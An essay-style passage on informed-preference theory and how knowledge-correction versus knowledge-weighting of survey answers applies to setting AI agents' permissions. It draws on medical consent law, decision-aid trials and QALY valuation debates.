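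A user might choose whichever payment setting is listed first, "ask me first" or "pay at once", even though she knows how common fraud is and what her bank refunds. Neither choice rests on a false belief, so we can't tell which one is the mistake by correcting her beliefs. We could say that she "really" prefers one of the settings, but only by assuming that she has an inner self that has already decided.

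*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by redefining "rational" as structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids having to ask how a hidden inner agent would reason. But the user could make her choices consistent by always picking "ask me first" or by always picking "pay at once", so we can't tell from consistency alone which she prefers.

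Daniel Hausman also replied to the three economists. In *On the Econ within* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), they acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. Their criticism also applies more strongly to some kinds of correction than to others. When a user is wrong about refunds, we can identify her mistake by reading the bank's rules, without a theory of her inner self. We still have to estimate what she would choose if she knew the rules.

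### Who works out the informed preference?

Whoever estimates what people would prefer if they were informed gains power by doing so. Harsanyi acknowledges that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. A company could claim that its users would prefer the cheapest setting if they understood the technology, and could attribute any objections from them to ignorance.

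Harsanyi's theory could allow further interference, because he also sets aside "spurious" preferences, such as those that come from compulsion or self-deception. But he is more restrained about actual people, and says that to find out whether a drug addict would be better off without the drug, we have to learn what the addict himself concludes after careful reflection. He also notes that Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. An outsider who estimated Freud's informed preference from what most patients want would have got it wrong.

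Shemmer suggests a limit on this power. The adviser must be able to justify the advice to the person herself, or at least to someone she has good reason to trust. Otherwise the advice becomes an imposition. Anyone who corrects survey answers could meet a practical version of this condition by publishing which belief they corrected, how they know it was false and how they estimated its effect on the answers. Consumer groups, for example, could then challenge the result on users' behalf.

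Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems help shape what people want, and that the way someone asks for a preference can change it. If a company's assistant has spent months encouraging users to let it act alone, their later approval is weak evidence that they would have wanted this anyway.

### Why this supports correction rather than weighting

If these theories survive the objections, at least in their modest forms, we should favour the user's informed preference over her uninformed one. Both of those preferences are hers, so it doesn't follow that the preference of the fraud analyst at the bank should count for more than hers.

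Theories that give authority to informed preferences attract people because they make a person's good depend on something in herself, as Loeb (1995) notes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. Otherwise, it would be unclear why she would take an interest in it. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* makes the related point that we should judge how well a person's life goes by her own ends. Replacing her preference with the analyst's would abandon that idea.

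Suppose 100 users are choosing the default setting for a payment agent, and 80 of them wrongly believe that the bank refunds every mistake. That false belief could change which setting the group chooses.

| | Pay at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 80 users with the false belief | 60 | 20 |
| 20 users who know the rules | 4 | 16 |
| Everyone, as they answered | 64 | 36 |
| Everyone, after correction | 54 | 46 |
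| Informed users count five times | 80 | 100 |

The corrected row assumes that 10 of the 60 misinformed users who chose "pay at once" would switch if they learned the truth. The rest pay only small bills and would still rather save the time. The 20 who know the rules mostly run businesses and receive large invoices, which is why they looked up the rules. Giving them five times the influence makes "ask first" win, although most users would choose "pay at once" if everybody knew the facts. The extra weight therefore favours people with large invoices rather than removing the effect of the false belief.

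Sidgwick's standard also applies to everyone, so even the fraud analyst's preference needs correcting if he misjudges what it is like to be a victim.

Sometimes, though, we can learn about one person's informed preference from another person's actual one. Sobel observes that we look for a restaurant in an unfamiliar town by asking people who know the local places and are likely to share our tastes. Similarly, if a researcher can't tell a user the bank's rules, the choices of informed users with similar bills and a similar attitude to risk are good evidence of what she would choose. Their answers would affect the estimate of her preference, but she would still count as one person. The answers of people unlike her would be weak evidence, however much they knew.

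A related argument for weighting is that we should rely less on misinformed answers because, on Hausman and McPherson's view, they are poor evidence of what would benefit the people who gave them. We should be less confident in those answers, but that doesn't make those people's welfare less important. A doctor with a blurred X-ray of one patient and a sharp X-ray of another should retake the first or find some other way to examine that patient, not treat him according to the other patient's X-ray.

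### When the harm falls on other people

So far, the person answering has also been the person who might lose money. The argument changes when the question is whether a chatbot should tell people which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. A respondent's informed preference may show what would be good for her, but not what would be good for a stranger who might be poisoned. Under the same theories, that would depend on what the stranger would want if he were informed.

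Harsanyi accepts that being informed isn't always enough to give a preference authority. He excludes preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if the person would keep them after learning every fact. But few people who want the chatbot to answer are malicious, so most of their preferences would still count.

In the introduction to their book, Sen and Williams describe Mr A, who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. They argue that the strength of his second desire doesn't make it morally more important, because what Ms B reads is her own business. Whether a person is protected from poisoning seems at least as much their own business as what they read. Even a respondent who knows exactly how many people the chatbot would help to poison can't accept that risk on their behalf as she could for herself.

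People's preferences about risky AI behaviour are not always evidence about their own welfare. Someone might want a chatbot to refuse certain questions because she worries about strangers, even though she would find the answers useful. Her preference doesn't show that she would be better off without them. Informed-desire theorists usually recognise this problem, and count only some of a person's informed desires towards her own good so that self-sacrifice remains possible.

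Correcting beliefs is still worthwhile in these cases. If a respondent says "yes" because she thinks nobody could misuse the answer, it would be misleading to report that she approves of a chatbot that occasionally helps a poisoner. Her corrected answer would show what she is prepared to support, given what it does to other people. But the reason for listening to it would have to be that her moral judgement is worth having, or that she has a right to a say in rules that affect everyone, and no longer that she is the best guide to her own good. An expert on poisons may know more about what the chatbot's answers could do, but he has no more right than she does to decide how much danger a stranger should face.

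## What happens when patients learn the risks?

Doctors usually know far more about the risks of a treatment than their patients do. For a long time, British law mostly let doctors decide how much to tell them. It now requires doctors to explain the important risks and leaves the choice to the patient. Her decision counts just as much even if she knew little to begin with.

### The duty to tell

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was pregnant and feared her baby was too big for her to deliver. When a mother has diabetes, there is a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during birth. Montgomery's obstetrician didn't mention this. The obstetrician thought a serious injury to the baby was very unlikely, and she expected that any diabetic patient told about the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in mothers' interests. The baby's shoulders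 did get stuck, and a lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy.

Under the older legal rule, the obstetrician was not negligent as long as a responsible body of doctors would also have said nothing about the risk. Kerr and Reed (2015), writing for the UK Supreme Court in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, rejected that rule. They accepted that doctors are the experts on which risks a treatment carries, but held that the patient is entitled to decide which to take, for reasons that may have nothing to do with medicine.

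A doctor must therefore take reasonable care to make sure the patient knows about any *material* risk of the recommended treatment, and about any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would.

The judges declined to set a percentage above which a risk becomes material, because its importance also depends on what the harm would do to the patient's life. They drew on an Australian case about a patient, already blind in one eye, whose operation could cause blindness in the other.

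Doctors can't meet this duty by reciting technical details that the patient can't follow, or by getting her to sign a form. They may stay silent in some emergencies, or if telling the patient would seriously damage her health, but not simply because they expect her to make a bad choice.

### A threshold instead of a sliding scale

Lady Hale, who agreed with Kerr and Reed, added that doctors must respect a patient's choice unless she lacks the legal capacity to decide. Capacity is, roughly, the ability to understand the relevant information and use it to reach a decision. Someone who has never heard of a risk can still have full capacity, because she could understand it if a doctor explained it. Above that threshold her choice stands, even if her doctors think it unwise. A professor of obstetrics has no more right to refuse a caesarean than a patient who left school at 16. (Neither of them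 can make a doctor provide a treatment that the doctor considers futile.)

Judges have not always treated patients so equally. In an earlier case, Lord Diplock had assumed that patients can't understand medical matters, except for "highly educated men of experience". Kerr and Reed replied that the law can no longer assume this of any patient. A good general education also doesn't guarantee that someone knows about a particular risk. Mrs Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology, and her mother and sister were both doctors, yet she needed her obstetrician to tell her about this one.

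A patient may also say she would rather not hear about the risks. Her doctor then has no duty to discuss them, and she still gets to decide.

Medicine therefore responds to ignorance mainly by informing people, but the courts also had to try something like correction. To win damages, Mrs Montgomery had to show that she would have chosen a caesarean if she had known the risk. The trial judge considered how she would have reacted to the very small risk of a grave injury to the baby, and found that she wouldn't have chosen one. The Supreme Court considered the much larger risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, and found that she probably would have. Judges disagreed about one woman's informed preference even after hearing about her case in detail, so researchers should be cautious about estimating the informed preferences of thousands of strangers.

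### How far do preferences move?

*The influence of the probability of survival on patients' preferences* (1994) reports interviews with 287 people aged 60 to 99 at a practice for older patients in Denver. When asked whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped during an acute illness, 41% said yes. After they learned that 10–17% of people in this situation survive to leave hospital, 22% wanted CPR.

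When the question was about a chronic illness with less than a year to live, support fell from 11% to 5% after the patients learned that the chance of survival was at most 5%.

The study had no comparison group, so some patients may have changed their answers because they sensed that the interviewer expected them to. They were also responding to an imagined cardiac arrest. Still, these limitations probably don't explain the whole drop.

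The 22% who still wanted CPR are just as important. They may have thought a one-in-ten chance of surviving was worth taking.

Randomised trials supply the missing comparison group. Several have tested decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or programs that set out the options and their risks before a patient chooses. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), an article in the medical journal *BMJ*, cites two in which better information reduced the demand for surgery. In a British trial of women with abnormal menstrual bleeding, 38% of those who received a decision aid and an interview about their preferences had surgery, compared with 48% of the others. In a Toronto trial, a decision aid lowered the share of heart patients with stable angina who preferred surgery from 75% to 58%.

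### Telling women about overdetection

Breast screening saves some lives, but it also finds cancers that would never have caused harm. This is called overdetection, and it leads some women to have unnecessary treatment. Most women don't know about overdetection.

In *Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection*, Hersch, Barratt and colleagues (2015) tested what happens when women learn about overdetection. They randomly divided 879 Australian women aged 48 to 50 into two groups. Both groups received a decision aid that covered false alarms and the deaths that screening prevents, but only one group's version explained overdetection. The researchers interviewed the women by telephone about three weeks later, and *Informing women about overdetection in breast cancer screening* reports what the women had done after two years.

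| | Told about overdetection | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Had adequate knowledge | 29% | 17% |
| Had a positive attitude to screening | 69% | 83% |
| Intended to have screening | 74% | 87% |
| Had screening within two years | 55% | 56% |

The information cut the share of women who said they would go for screening by 13 percentage points, but it didn't visibly change how many went. Perhaps a reminder letter or a doctor's advice influenced them more on the day than a leaflet they had read long before. In both groups, many fewer women went than had said they would.

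Trials in other countries have had mixed results. In Italy, *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice* found that a web-based aid made more women aware of overdetection (38% against 25%), while attendance was almost identical at 84% and 83%. But in France, *Decision aid on breast cancer screening reduces attendance rate* (Bourmaud, Soler-Michel and colleagues, 2016) found that fewer women attended after receiving a decision aid leaflet. Information about the harms of screening doesn't change people's choices by a fixed amount, so a researcher can't use the change measured in one population to correct another population's answers.

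Decision aids reliably improve people's knowledge. The latest review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). It combines 209 trials with 107,698 participants and covers 71 decisions. People who used decision aids scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than people who received usual care. They were also 1.94 times as likely to estimate the risks accurately. If 30 in 100 people would normally get the risks right, about 58 would with a decision aid.

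In the review, people who used decision aids were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, although the evidence for this is less certain. They regretted their decisions about as much as people who didn't use the aids. Using an aid during a consultation added only a minute and a half on average, so lack of time is a weak reason for leaving patients uninformed.

### What counts as an informed choice?

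*A measure of informed choice* (Marteau, Dormandy and Michie, 2001) introduced the questionnaire most widely used in screening research to test whether a choice is informed. The paper defines an informed choice as one that rests on relevant knowledge, fits the person's values and leads to action. The questionnaire has eight questions about knowledge and four about the person's attitude to the screening test. Researchers then compare her attitude with what she did or, if they can't observe that, with what she intends to do.

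| Knowledge | Attitude to the test | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Positive | Has the test | Informed |
| Adequate | Negative | Declines | Informed |
| Adequate | Positive | Declines | Not informed |
| Adequate | Negative | Has the test | Not informed |
| Inadequate | Either | Either | Not informed |

A woman who understands the test and turns it down counts as a success, even if her doctor would rather she had gone. A well-informed woman who wants the test but misses it because she couldn't get time off work counts as a failure, as does a woman who knows very little but makes the choice she would have made with full information.

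In a Spanish trial, *Effect of information about the benefits and harms of mammography*, only 0.5% of women who received the standard leaflet, which didn't mention any harms, made an informed choice, compared with 23.2% of those who received a decision aid. Yet the two groups had similar attitudes and intentions. Giving less weight to the preferences of the women who received the standard leaflet would have penalised them for ignorance that had little effect on what they wanted as a group.

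It's also hard to say how much knowledge is enough. *Common methods of measuring 'informed choice' in screening participation* (Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a study with 13 knowledge questions. If the researchers required 8 correct answers, 88% of people counted as having made an informed choice, but if they required all 13, only 19% did. Researchers also have to judge what people need to know, such as whether a woman must know that screening saves about one life for every 200 women screened, or only that it saves lives. In the Australian trial, 24% of the women who had learned about overdetection made an informed choice, but 50% did if the researchers ignored questions about numbers.

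Ghanouni and colleagues doubt that researchers will ever agree on a threshold, and recommend reporting the answers to each question separately. The lack of an agreed threshold is a serious problem for weighting people's preferences about AI by how much they know, because a small change in the threshold could decide whether most people's preferences count in full.

Even a low pass mark can exclude most people. *A Personalised and Gamified Digital Decision Aid for Colorectal Cancer Screening*, a recent trial of bowel cancer screening, found that only 19% of participants had adequate knowledge at the start, even though this required only 7 correct answers out of 13. Nobody concluded that the other 81% should lose their say in whether to have the test. Researchers use the measure to judge whether patients are being given good enough information.

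### Can doctors work out what patients want?

Doctors often have to recommend a treatment to a patient who can't or won't study the options. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Patients' preferences matter*, argue that the doctor then needs to diagnose both the disease and the patient's preference, meaning what she would choose if she were fully informed. This "preference diagnosis" is a form of correction, done one patient at a time.

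They imagine a 78-year-old woman called Susan, who has heart failure and breast cancer. Her surgeon insists on removing the breast. Later she learns that a friend of the same age has chosen hormone therapy to slow her own cancer, expecting to die of something else first. Susan would have done the same if she had known she could. The surgeon diagnosed her cancer correctly but was wrong about which treatment she would want.

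The evidence suggests that doctors are often poor at judging what matters to their patients. Mulley and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Lee and others in which doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients regarded keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also thought that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but 59% did. Doctors can evidently know a great deal about cancer without knowing what a patient cares about. AI experts could make the same mistake when estimating what a better-informed public would want.

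A doctor who knows what most informed patients prefer can still misjudge an individual patient. *When informed all women do not prefer breast conservation* (2009) reports that 35% of women in one study preferred to have the whole breast removed even though they fully understood the alternatives, so a doctor who relied on the majority's preference would have misjudged these women.

*Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, which Mulley and his co-authors based on their longer report, suggests a more careful procedure. The doctor starts with a guess about the patient's preferences, based on what patients with the same illness have said matters most to them. He then discusses the options with her and watches how she reacts. If she still wants a recommendation, he checks that he has understood her priorities before giving one, and then asks whether it feels right to her. The patient can correct the doctor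 at every stage, whereas survey respondents usually can't correct a researcher who has adjusted their answers.

Two of the three have an interest in promoting decision aids, because Mulley receives fees and royalties from them and Elwyn founded a group that develops them. They also claim that informed patients choose fewer treatments and that this could save the National Health Service billions of pounds. The Cochrane review is more cautious and calls for further research on costs. But the figures on doctors' mistakes come from a separate study and don't depend on whether decision aids save money.

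### Setting an AI agent's permissions

The medical approach works well because the patient bears most of the risk herself, she can refuse, and the doctor can often give her probabilities from trials or earlier patients' records. How far do these conditions hold for a user deciding whether her payment agent may pay invoices without asking?

If the agent can use only the user's own account, she bears the loss. She can also refuse to let it act alone, provided that it still works when it has to ask her first. If the company offers the agent only to people who let it act alone, refusing means doing without it, and her agreement is weaker evidence of how much risk she is happy to take.

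Reliable probabilities are harder to get for AI agents. The patients in Denver could reconsider CPR because somebody had counted how many people survived it. A company can count how often its agent has paid fake invoices, but fraudsters change their methods and the company changes the agent, so last year's figure may be wrong this year. The company can still tell users the figure and explain why it might change.

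The *Montgomery* ruling is about medical treatment and puts no duty on AI companies, but its reasoning fits this case well. Under that reasoning, the company would have to mention any risk that a reasonable user would care about, and any that it should know would matter to this particular user. If her agent can see that a single lost payment would leave her unable to pay the rent, a general warning about fraud would not be enough. A long list of technical permissions above an "Allow" button would be equivalent to the consent form that Kerr and Reed thought inadequate. Expecting informed users to choose the slower setting wouldn't justify keeping quiet, just as expecting patients to choose caesareans didn't justify the obstetrician's silence.

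Once the company has explained the risk, the user's choice should stand. She may still know less than a fraud analyst, but her choice determines only what her own agent does, and the analyst can choose differently for his. Nobody has to combine their preferences, so there is no need to decide how much weight each gets.

### When other people share the risk

Much of this changes if the agent can also pay from an account she shares with her partner, or answer emails from her customers. Her partner or customers could then lose money because of a permission they never gave, and she cannot consent for them, however well informed she is.

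Mrs Montgomery's case also involved a shared risk, and the baby could suffer worse injuries than she could. Lady Hale still said that a pregnant woman may accept risks to herself and her baby to have a natural birth, and that doctors must respect her choice. But any way of delivering the baby involves the mother's body, and nobody may operate on her without her consent. A member of the public who wants a chatbot to answer the household chemicals question has no comparable claim over the stranger who might be poisoned.

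The right not to know is also harder to defend for AI behaviour than in medicine. A patient who prefers not to hear the risks of her own operation mainly risks her own health. A respondent who refuses to read how often a chatbot's answers help poisoners, and then votes to allow those answers, exposes other people to a risk she chose not to learn about. This strengthens the case for informing people before they answer, as a deliberative poll does. It may also make it more tempting to weight answers by knowledge, since one reason to let patients make ill-informed choices is that they mostly bear the consequences themselves.

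Individual consent doesn't work for the release of a powerful AI model, because there are no reliable odds to give people and nobody can opt out of a catastrophe. If everyone had a patient's right to refuse, one person could block the release for the whole world. Without that right, some people have to live with a risk they rejected, and someone must decide how to combine the answers of those who accept the risk and those who don't. The law on consent to treatment has no method for this, because it leaves each patient to decide about her own treatment. Health services do need such a method when they decide which treatments to pay for, since money spent on one group of patients is not available for another.

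## Should patients or the public value states of illness?

When Britain's National Health Service (NHS) decides whether to pay for a migraine drug or a cancer drug, it needs a common measure of their benefits. Health economists usually use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies each year of life by a number for how good the person's health is, where 1 means full health and 0 means being dead.

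Health economists have long argued over whether patients or the public should supply that number for each illness. Patients know what their illness is like, while most members of the public have to imagine it.

### A cure worth 4 QALYs or 2

One way to get the number is the *time trade-off*. A researcher asks people to compare living for ten more years with an illness, such as severe arthritis, to living for a shorter time in full health. The researcher then changes the shorter time until the two options seem equally good to them.

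Suppose members of the public are indifferent between ten years with arthritis and six healthy years. They would give up four years to be rid of the illness, so its value is 6/10, or 0.6. People who have arthritis might give up only two, which makes the value 0.8.

Suppose a cure costs £60,000 and lasts ten years. By the public's values, it raises each of those years from 0.6 to 1, a gain of 10 × 0.4 = 4 QALYs. By the patients' values, it gains only 10 × 0.2 = 2 QALYs.

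| | Public's value (0.6) | Patients' value (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs from curing the illness for ten years | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per QALY at £60,000 | £15,000 | £30,000 |
| QALYs from ten extra years of life with the illness | 6 | 8 |
| Cost per QALY at £60,000 | £10,000 | £7,500 |

NICE, which assesses whether treatments are good value for the NHS in England, uses thresholds of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY to appraise medicines. Against these thresholds, the cure looks well worth its price under the public's values but borderline under the patients' values.

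Patients know the illness best, but using their values instead of the public's makes a cure look less beneficial, because patients see less to gain from it. A treatment that keeps people alive without curing them looks more beneficial, because patients place a higher value on each extra year with the illness.

### How far patients and the public disagree

The size of the gap between patients' and the public's ratings depends on what researchers ask. *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations* found that injured New Zealanders mostly rated their own health higher than the public rated the same states from a description. According to the study, the differences were large enough to affect decisions about which treatments to fund.

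But *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* cites a meta-analysis in which patients and the public gave almost identical values to imagined states. In the studies that used the time trade-off, patients even gave lower values than the public. The example of the cure therefore shows a pattern that is common when patients value their own health, but that doesn't always hold for people who have been ill.

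This suggests that a patient valuing her own health is likely drawing on details that a short description leaves out, including how she has learned to cope, rather than simply wanting different things from life than the public does.

### Does the public know what illness does to people's lives?

Most research on this dispute compares the values that patients and the public give to states of illness. Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2017), in *Are preferences over health states informed?*, instead tested the beliefs behind the public's values. They reasoned that people care about an illness because of its consequences, such as losing their independence. How much independence matters to someone is a value judgement, but the public can be factually wrong about how much of it people with a given illness have.

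In one study, researchers asked 62 members of the public in Sheffield to imagine six states of health. The descriptions of these states came from the EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire about walking, washing and dressing, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. For each state, the participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they would be able to do what they wanted, enjoy life, be independent, have satisfying relationships and avoid being a burden on others.

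The researchers then used an online survey of 8,022 people in six countries, 79% of whom reported a diagnosed disease. Respondents had described their own health on the EQ-5D and answered similar questions about their lives. The researchers used these answers to estimate what life is like in each of the six health states.

The two surveys used different scales, so the researchers could compare only how the states ranked in each. They compared all 15 pairs of the six states on five consequences, for a total of 75 comparisons. In 8 of these (11%), the order the public expected differed from the order in the experience data.

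That figure makes the public look more accurate than it was, because in many pairs one state was at least as good as the other in every respect, and hardly anyone could rank them wrongly. Among the 35 comparisons that required some judgement, the public got 23% wrong.

Five of the eight errors were the same mistake, repeated for every consequence. The public expected moderate trouble with walking to be worse than moderate trouble with usual activities, such as work or housework, but the experience data indicated the opposite.

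Two more errors concerned mental health. The participants compared two people. The first has severe anxiety or depression but can walk and wash without difficulty. The second is in extreme pain, can barely walk and is moderately anxious or depressed. The participants expected the second person to enjoy life less and have worse relationships, but the experience data suggested that the first person would. The set of British public values quoted in the study gives the first state 0.476 and the second −0.118, which means that the public considers the second state worse than being dead.

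The remaining error was that the public overestimated how much anxiety and pain reduce independence, compared with trouble walking and washing. The participants also ranked the six states in the same order for all five consequences. Perhaps they formed an overall impression of how bad each state was and used it to answer every question.

Karimi and colleagues call the study a pilot, and some of the errors may not be real. The study had few participants, of whom two-thirds had a degree and a third were students. The researchers couldn't test for statistical significance because the public's ranking used only the average rating of each state. To measure enjoyment, they had to use a question about how happy people had felt the day before, and depression naturally lowers the answers. Very few of the 8,022 people were in the worst states (only 30 were unable to walk about), and poor relationships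 may cause depression as well as result from it.

Still, the study's participants were right about most comparisons, so calling the public "uninformed" is too crude. Their mistakes concerned particular facts that a researcher could explain to them, and giving all their answers less weight would not fix those mistakes.

### Adaptation to illness

People who become ill or disabled often adapt, and the public tends not to foresee this. In *Whom should we ask?*, Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) reviewed 82 articles that argue for using patients' or the public's values, and found that both sides appeal to adaptation.

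Supporters of patients' values say that someone who hasn't been ill imagines the shock of becoming ill and overlooks what stays the same. A cyclist who loses the use of her legs may take up wheelchair sport. Others get better at using the abilities they still have, or find new goals that matter just as much to them. If patients' lives are better than the public expects, the public's values are too low.

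Supporters of using the public's values point out that patients can adapt in less welcome ways. Patients may deny how poor their health is, forget what full health was like, or expect less from life because they think they have no choice. Helgesson and colleagues quote a comparison with a slave who is content with slavery. The slave still lacks freedom, so his contentment doesn't show that he has lost nothing.

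The theories of informed preference help with only some of these cases. A patient who denies her symptoms has a false belief, which a researcher could try to correct. But a patient who used to love mountaineering and no longer wants to climb may not be wrong about anything. We can't decide whether her high rating of her health is a mistake without knowing what the rating is supposed to measure.

If a measure of health covers only how a patient's life feels to her, nobody else can correct her. If it also covers what she is able to do, then losing the ability to climb counts against her health whether or not she misses it, and a healthy person may notice the loss more readily than she does. Helgesson and colleagues think the case against using patients' values depends on including such lost opportunities.

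Both groups also misjudge states of health far from their own. To a healthy person, being paralysed on one side may seem about as bad as having the same paralysis and being unable to speak, but to someone living with the paralysis the difference is enormous. A patient far from full health may find it hard to judge how much better full health would be, which could lead her to give up too few years in a time trade-off.

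### Accuracy and who should decide

Helgesson and colleagues think many of the arguments in this debate don't bear on whose values are more accurate, and they call two kinds irrelevant.

A set of values isn't more accurate because it helps patients, though some authors favour values for that reason. The same reason can support either side, since the public's values favour cures and patients' values favour treatments that extend life.

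Others argue that taxpayers fund the health service and should therefore set the values. Helgesson and colleagues reply that this confuses measuring how bad an illness is with deciding how to spend public money. Taxpayers may well be entitled to decide whether the NHS spends more on arthritis or on depression, but it doesn't follow that they know how bad either condition is.

The usual surveys ask members of the public what they would want for themselves, not how to spend the money. In a time trade-off, each person says how many years of life she would give up to avoid having an illness herself. Helgesson and colleagues note that an average of these answers is no more "social" than an average of patients' answers. A taxpayer who thinks the NHS neglects mental illness can't express that view by saying how many years of her own life she would give up.

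A stronger version of the argument treats public health care as a kind of insurance. People pay before they know which illnesses they will get, so perhaps the values used should be the ones they hold at that point. But someone choosing insurance would want to know what the illnesses are like, so the argument is a reason both to ask the public and to inform them first.

Supporters of using the public's values also worry that patients will exaggerate how bad their illness is so that the health service pays for treatment. Helgesson and colleagues accept that this is relevant but doubt that it happens much, because patients often rate their health higher than the public does, which makes cures look less worthwhile. Their reply works less well for treatments that extend life, where a high rating strengthens the case for treatment.

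They conclude that patients' values are probably more accurate, mainly because patients know more about the illness, but they don't consider this conclusive. They disclose in the review that one of them had previously published a set of values from people rating their own health.

It also seems unjust if patients who work hard to adapt lose out because their higher ratings make a cure look too expensive. But a health service can deal with this when it sets priorities, without asking anyone to misreport how they feel. NICE already makes one such adjustment by multiplying the QALYs from some treatments for severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. It does this in a separate step, so anyone who disagrees with the extra weight can see it and argue against it.

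### An informed sample of the public

An American expert panel proposed a compromise in 1996. According to *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, the panel thought the best source of society's preferences was a representative sample of "fully informed members of the community". The public would still value states of illness, but people would learn about an illness before valuing it.

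Karimi and colleagues suggest telling the public more about patients' experience. Judging by their results, a briefing might need to cover topics such as what severe depression does to people's relationships. It could also explain how patients adapt.

Giving people more information may not be enough. Helgesson and colleagues expect them to keep focusing too much on what an illness takes away. The wording of the information also matters, since "most patients come to enjoy life again" and "most patients stop hoping to return to work" could both be true of the same illness but give different impressions of it.

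Karimi and colleagues also suggest that researchers could avoid some of the guesswork by asking the public to value the consequences of illness directly. A person would say how much it matters to her to be independent or to have close relationships, instead of imagining "moderate problems in walking about". Patients, who know their own lives best, would report how much independence and friendship they have, and every member of the public would have an equal say in how much those things matter.

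### The rules in England and Sweden

England uses the public's values. NICE's manuals require these values to come from a representative sample of the British population, according to its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026). But patients describe their own health before and after treatment by filling in the EQ-5D questionnaire. NICE then converts their answers into a number using a *value set*, a formula based on how the public valued such states.

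In August 2026 NICE confirmed that it would replace its value set, which was based on data from the early 1990s, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article from the British pharmaceutical industry's association. Researchers recalculated 39 earlier funding decisions with the new values. The median cost per QALY fell by 12% for cancer medicines and rose by 59% for medicines that don't extend life and treat conditions other than cancer, such as migraine and psoriasis.

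As in the arthritis example, if a new value set gives higher values to states of illness, relieving an illness gains fewer QALYs and extending a sick person's life gains more. The values differ partly because the public's preferences have changed, and partly because the questionnaire is more detailed and the statistical methods are better. So even a country that has settled whom to ask can get very different results depending on how and when it asks.

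Sweden's 2003 guidelines, by contrast, preferred values from people who had the condition to an average from people who had only read a description of it. TLV, the agency that decides which medicines the state subsidises, has since replaced its guidance. Its *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026), general guidelines that apply from 1 October 2026, require QALY values to start from patients' own accounts of their quality of life.

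Companies can meet this requirement by asking patients for a time trade-off, or by using patients' answers to a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D. Companies that use a questionnaire must state which value set they used, but TLV doesn't specify here whether it has to come from patients or the public, or repeat the preference from 2003. In *Nya allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2025), its consultation on a draft, TLV said that this part of the guidelines would change nothing in substance.

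The two countries are therefore more alike than the usual contrast suggests. Both ask patients to describe their health, but they differ over who then judges how good or bad that health is, and the new Swedish wording allows some flexibility on this.

### What carries over to AI

Victims of AI-enabled fraud or abuse are in a similar position to patients. Someone who has lost her rent money to a fake invoice, or whose former partner has spread fake nude images of her, knows things about the harm that other people have to imagine. A company deciding how cautious its payment agent should be could repeat Karimi and colleagues' test. It would ask ordinary users what they expect to happen after losing money to fraud, including how long they would take to recover it and whether they would miss other payments, and compare their answers with what victims report.

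If users were wrong, the company could tell them what victims had said and ask for their preferences again. It would not need to give victims extra votes on the agent's default setting. Victims know how bad the harm is, but they may know no better than anyone else how often it happens. Health economists don't ask patients how well a drug works, because clinical trials measure that. Similarly, the company can get the frequency of fraud from its payment records and learn about the harm from victims.

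Victims may also adapt. A woman who lost her savings and gave up on buying a house may be content five years later, but that wouldn't show that the loss was small. Someone defrauded last week might overestimate the harm because she assumes she will always feel this bad. Researchers should therefore ask victims at different times, and ask both how they feel and what they can no longer do. However, some victims of abuse would rather not go over it again for a survey.

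Like the public's values in the arthritis example, ordinary users' fears may exceed what victims report. Better information could then make people more willing to let an agent act alone. Anyone who wants to consult victims because they expect them to support stricter limits should be prepared for this. (Victims may have a special claim to be heard because they are more exposed to the harm, but that is a separate reason from what they know.)

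In the household chemicals question, poisoning victims know the harm best, but even a careful survey of them would leave out the worst cases, because only survivors can answer it.

Nobody has lived through a worldwide collapse of civilisation, and nobody would survive human extinction to report on it. The argument for preferring patients' valuations to the public's therefore doesn't support preferring anyone's here. Survivors of wars and epidemics can tell us what it is like when hospitals close or food runs out, and their accounts are worth including in a briefing. AI researchers may have better estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, but like everyone else, they can only imagine how bad it would be.

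## Can beliefs about a risk be separated from values?

A user who wants her payment agent to pay invoices immediately has a belief about how often invoices are fake and a view about how bad it would be to lose the money. Learning the true rate of fraud would change her belief, but she might mind a loss just as much as before. If a researcher could tell the two apart, he could correct her belief and let her decide how much a loss matters.

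### Five users who agree

Suppose that paying at once saves each user £1 worth of time on every invoice. Sometimes the invoice is fake, and the user then suffers a loss, which includes the money and everything that follows from losing it. If user i puts the probability at p_i and regards the loss as equivalent to L_i pounds, then paying at once is worth, on average,

1 − p_i × L_i

pounds to her. She favours it when this is above zero. The formula contains a belief, p_i, and a value, L_i.

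Suppose five people use an agent that pays a fake invoice 1% of the time. Three wrongly believe the chance is 0.1%, and the other two know it is 1%.

| Users | Believed chance | Loss | Worth of paying at once, by their own belief | Worth of paying at once at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two misinformed users | 0.1% | £200 | £0.80 | −£1.00 |
| One misinformed user | 0.1% | £400 | £0.60 | −£3.00 |
| Two informed users | 1% | £80 | £0.20 | £0.20 |

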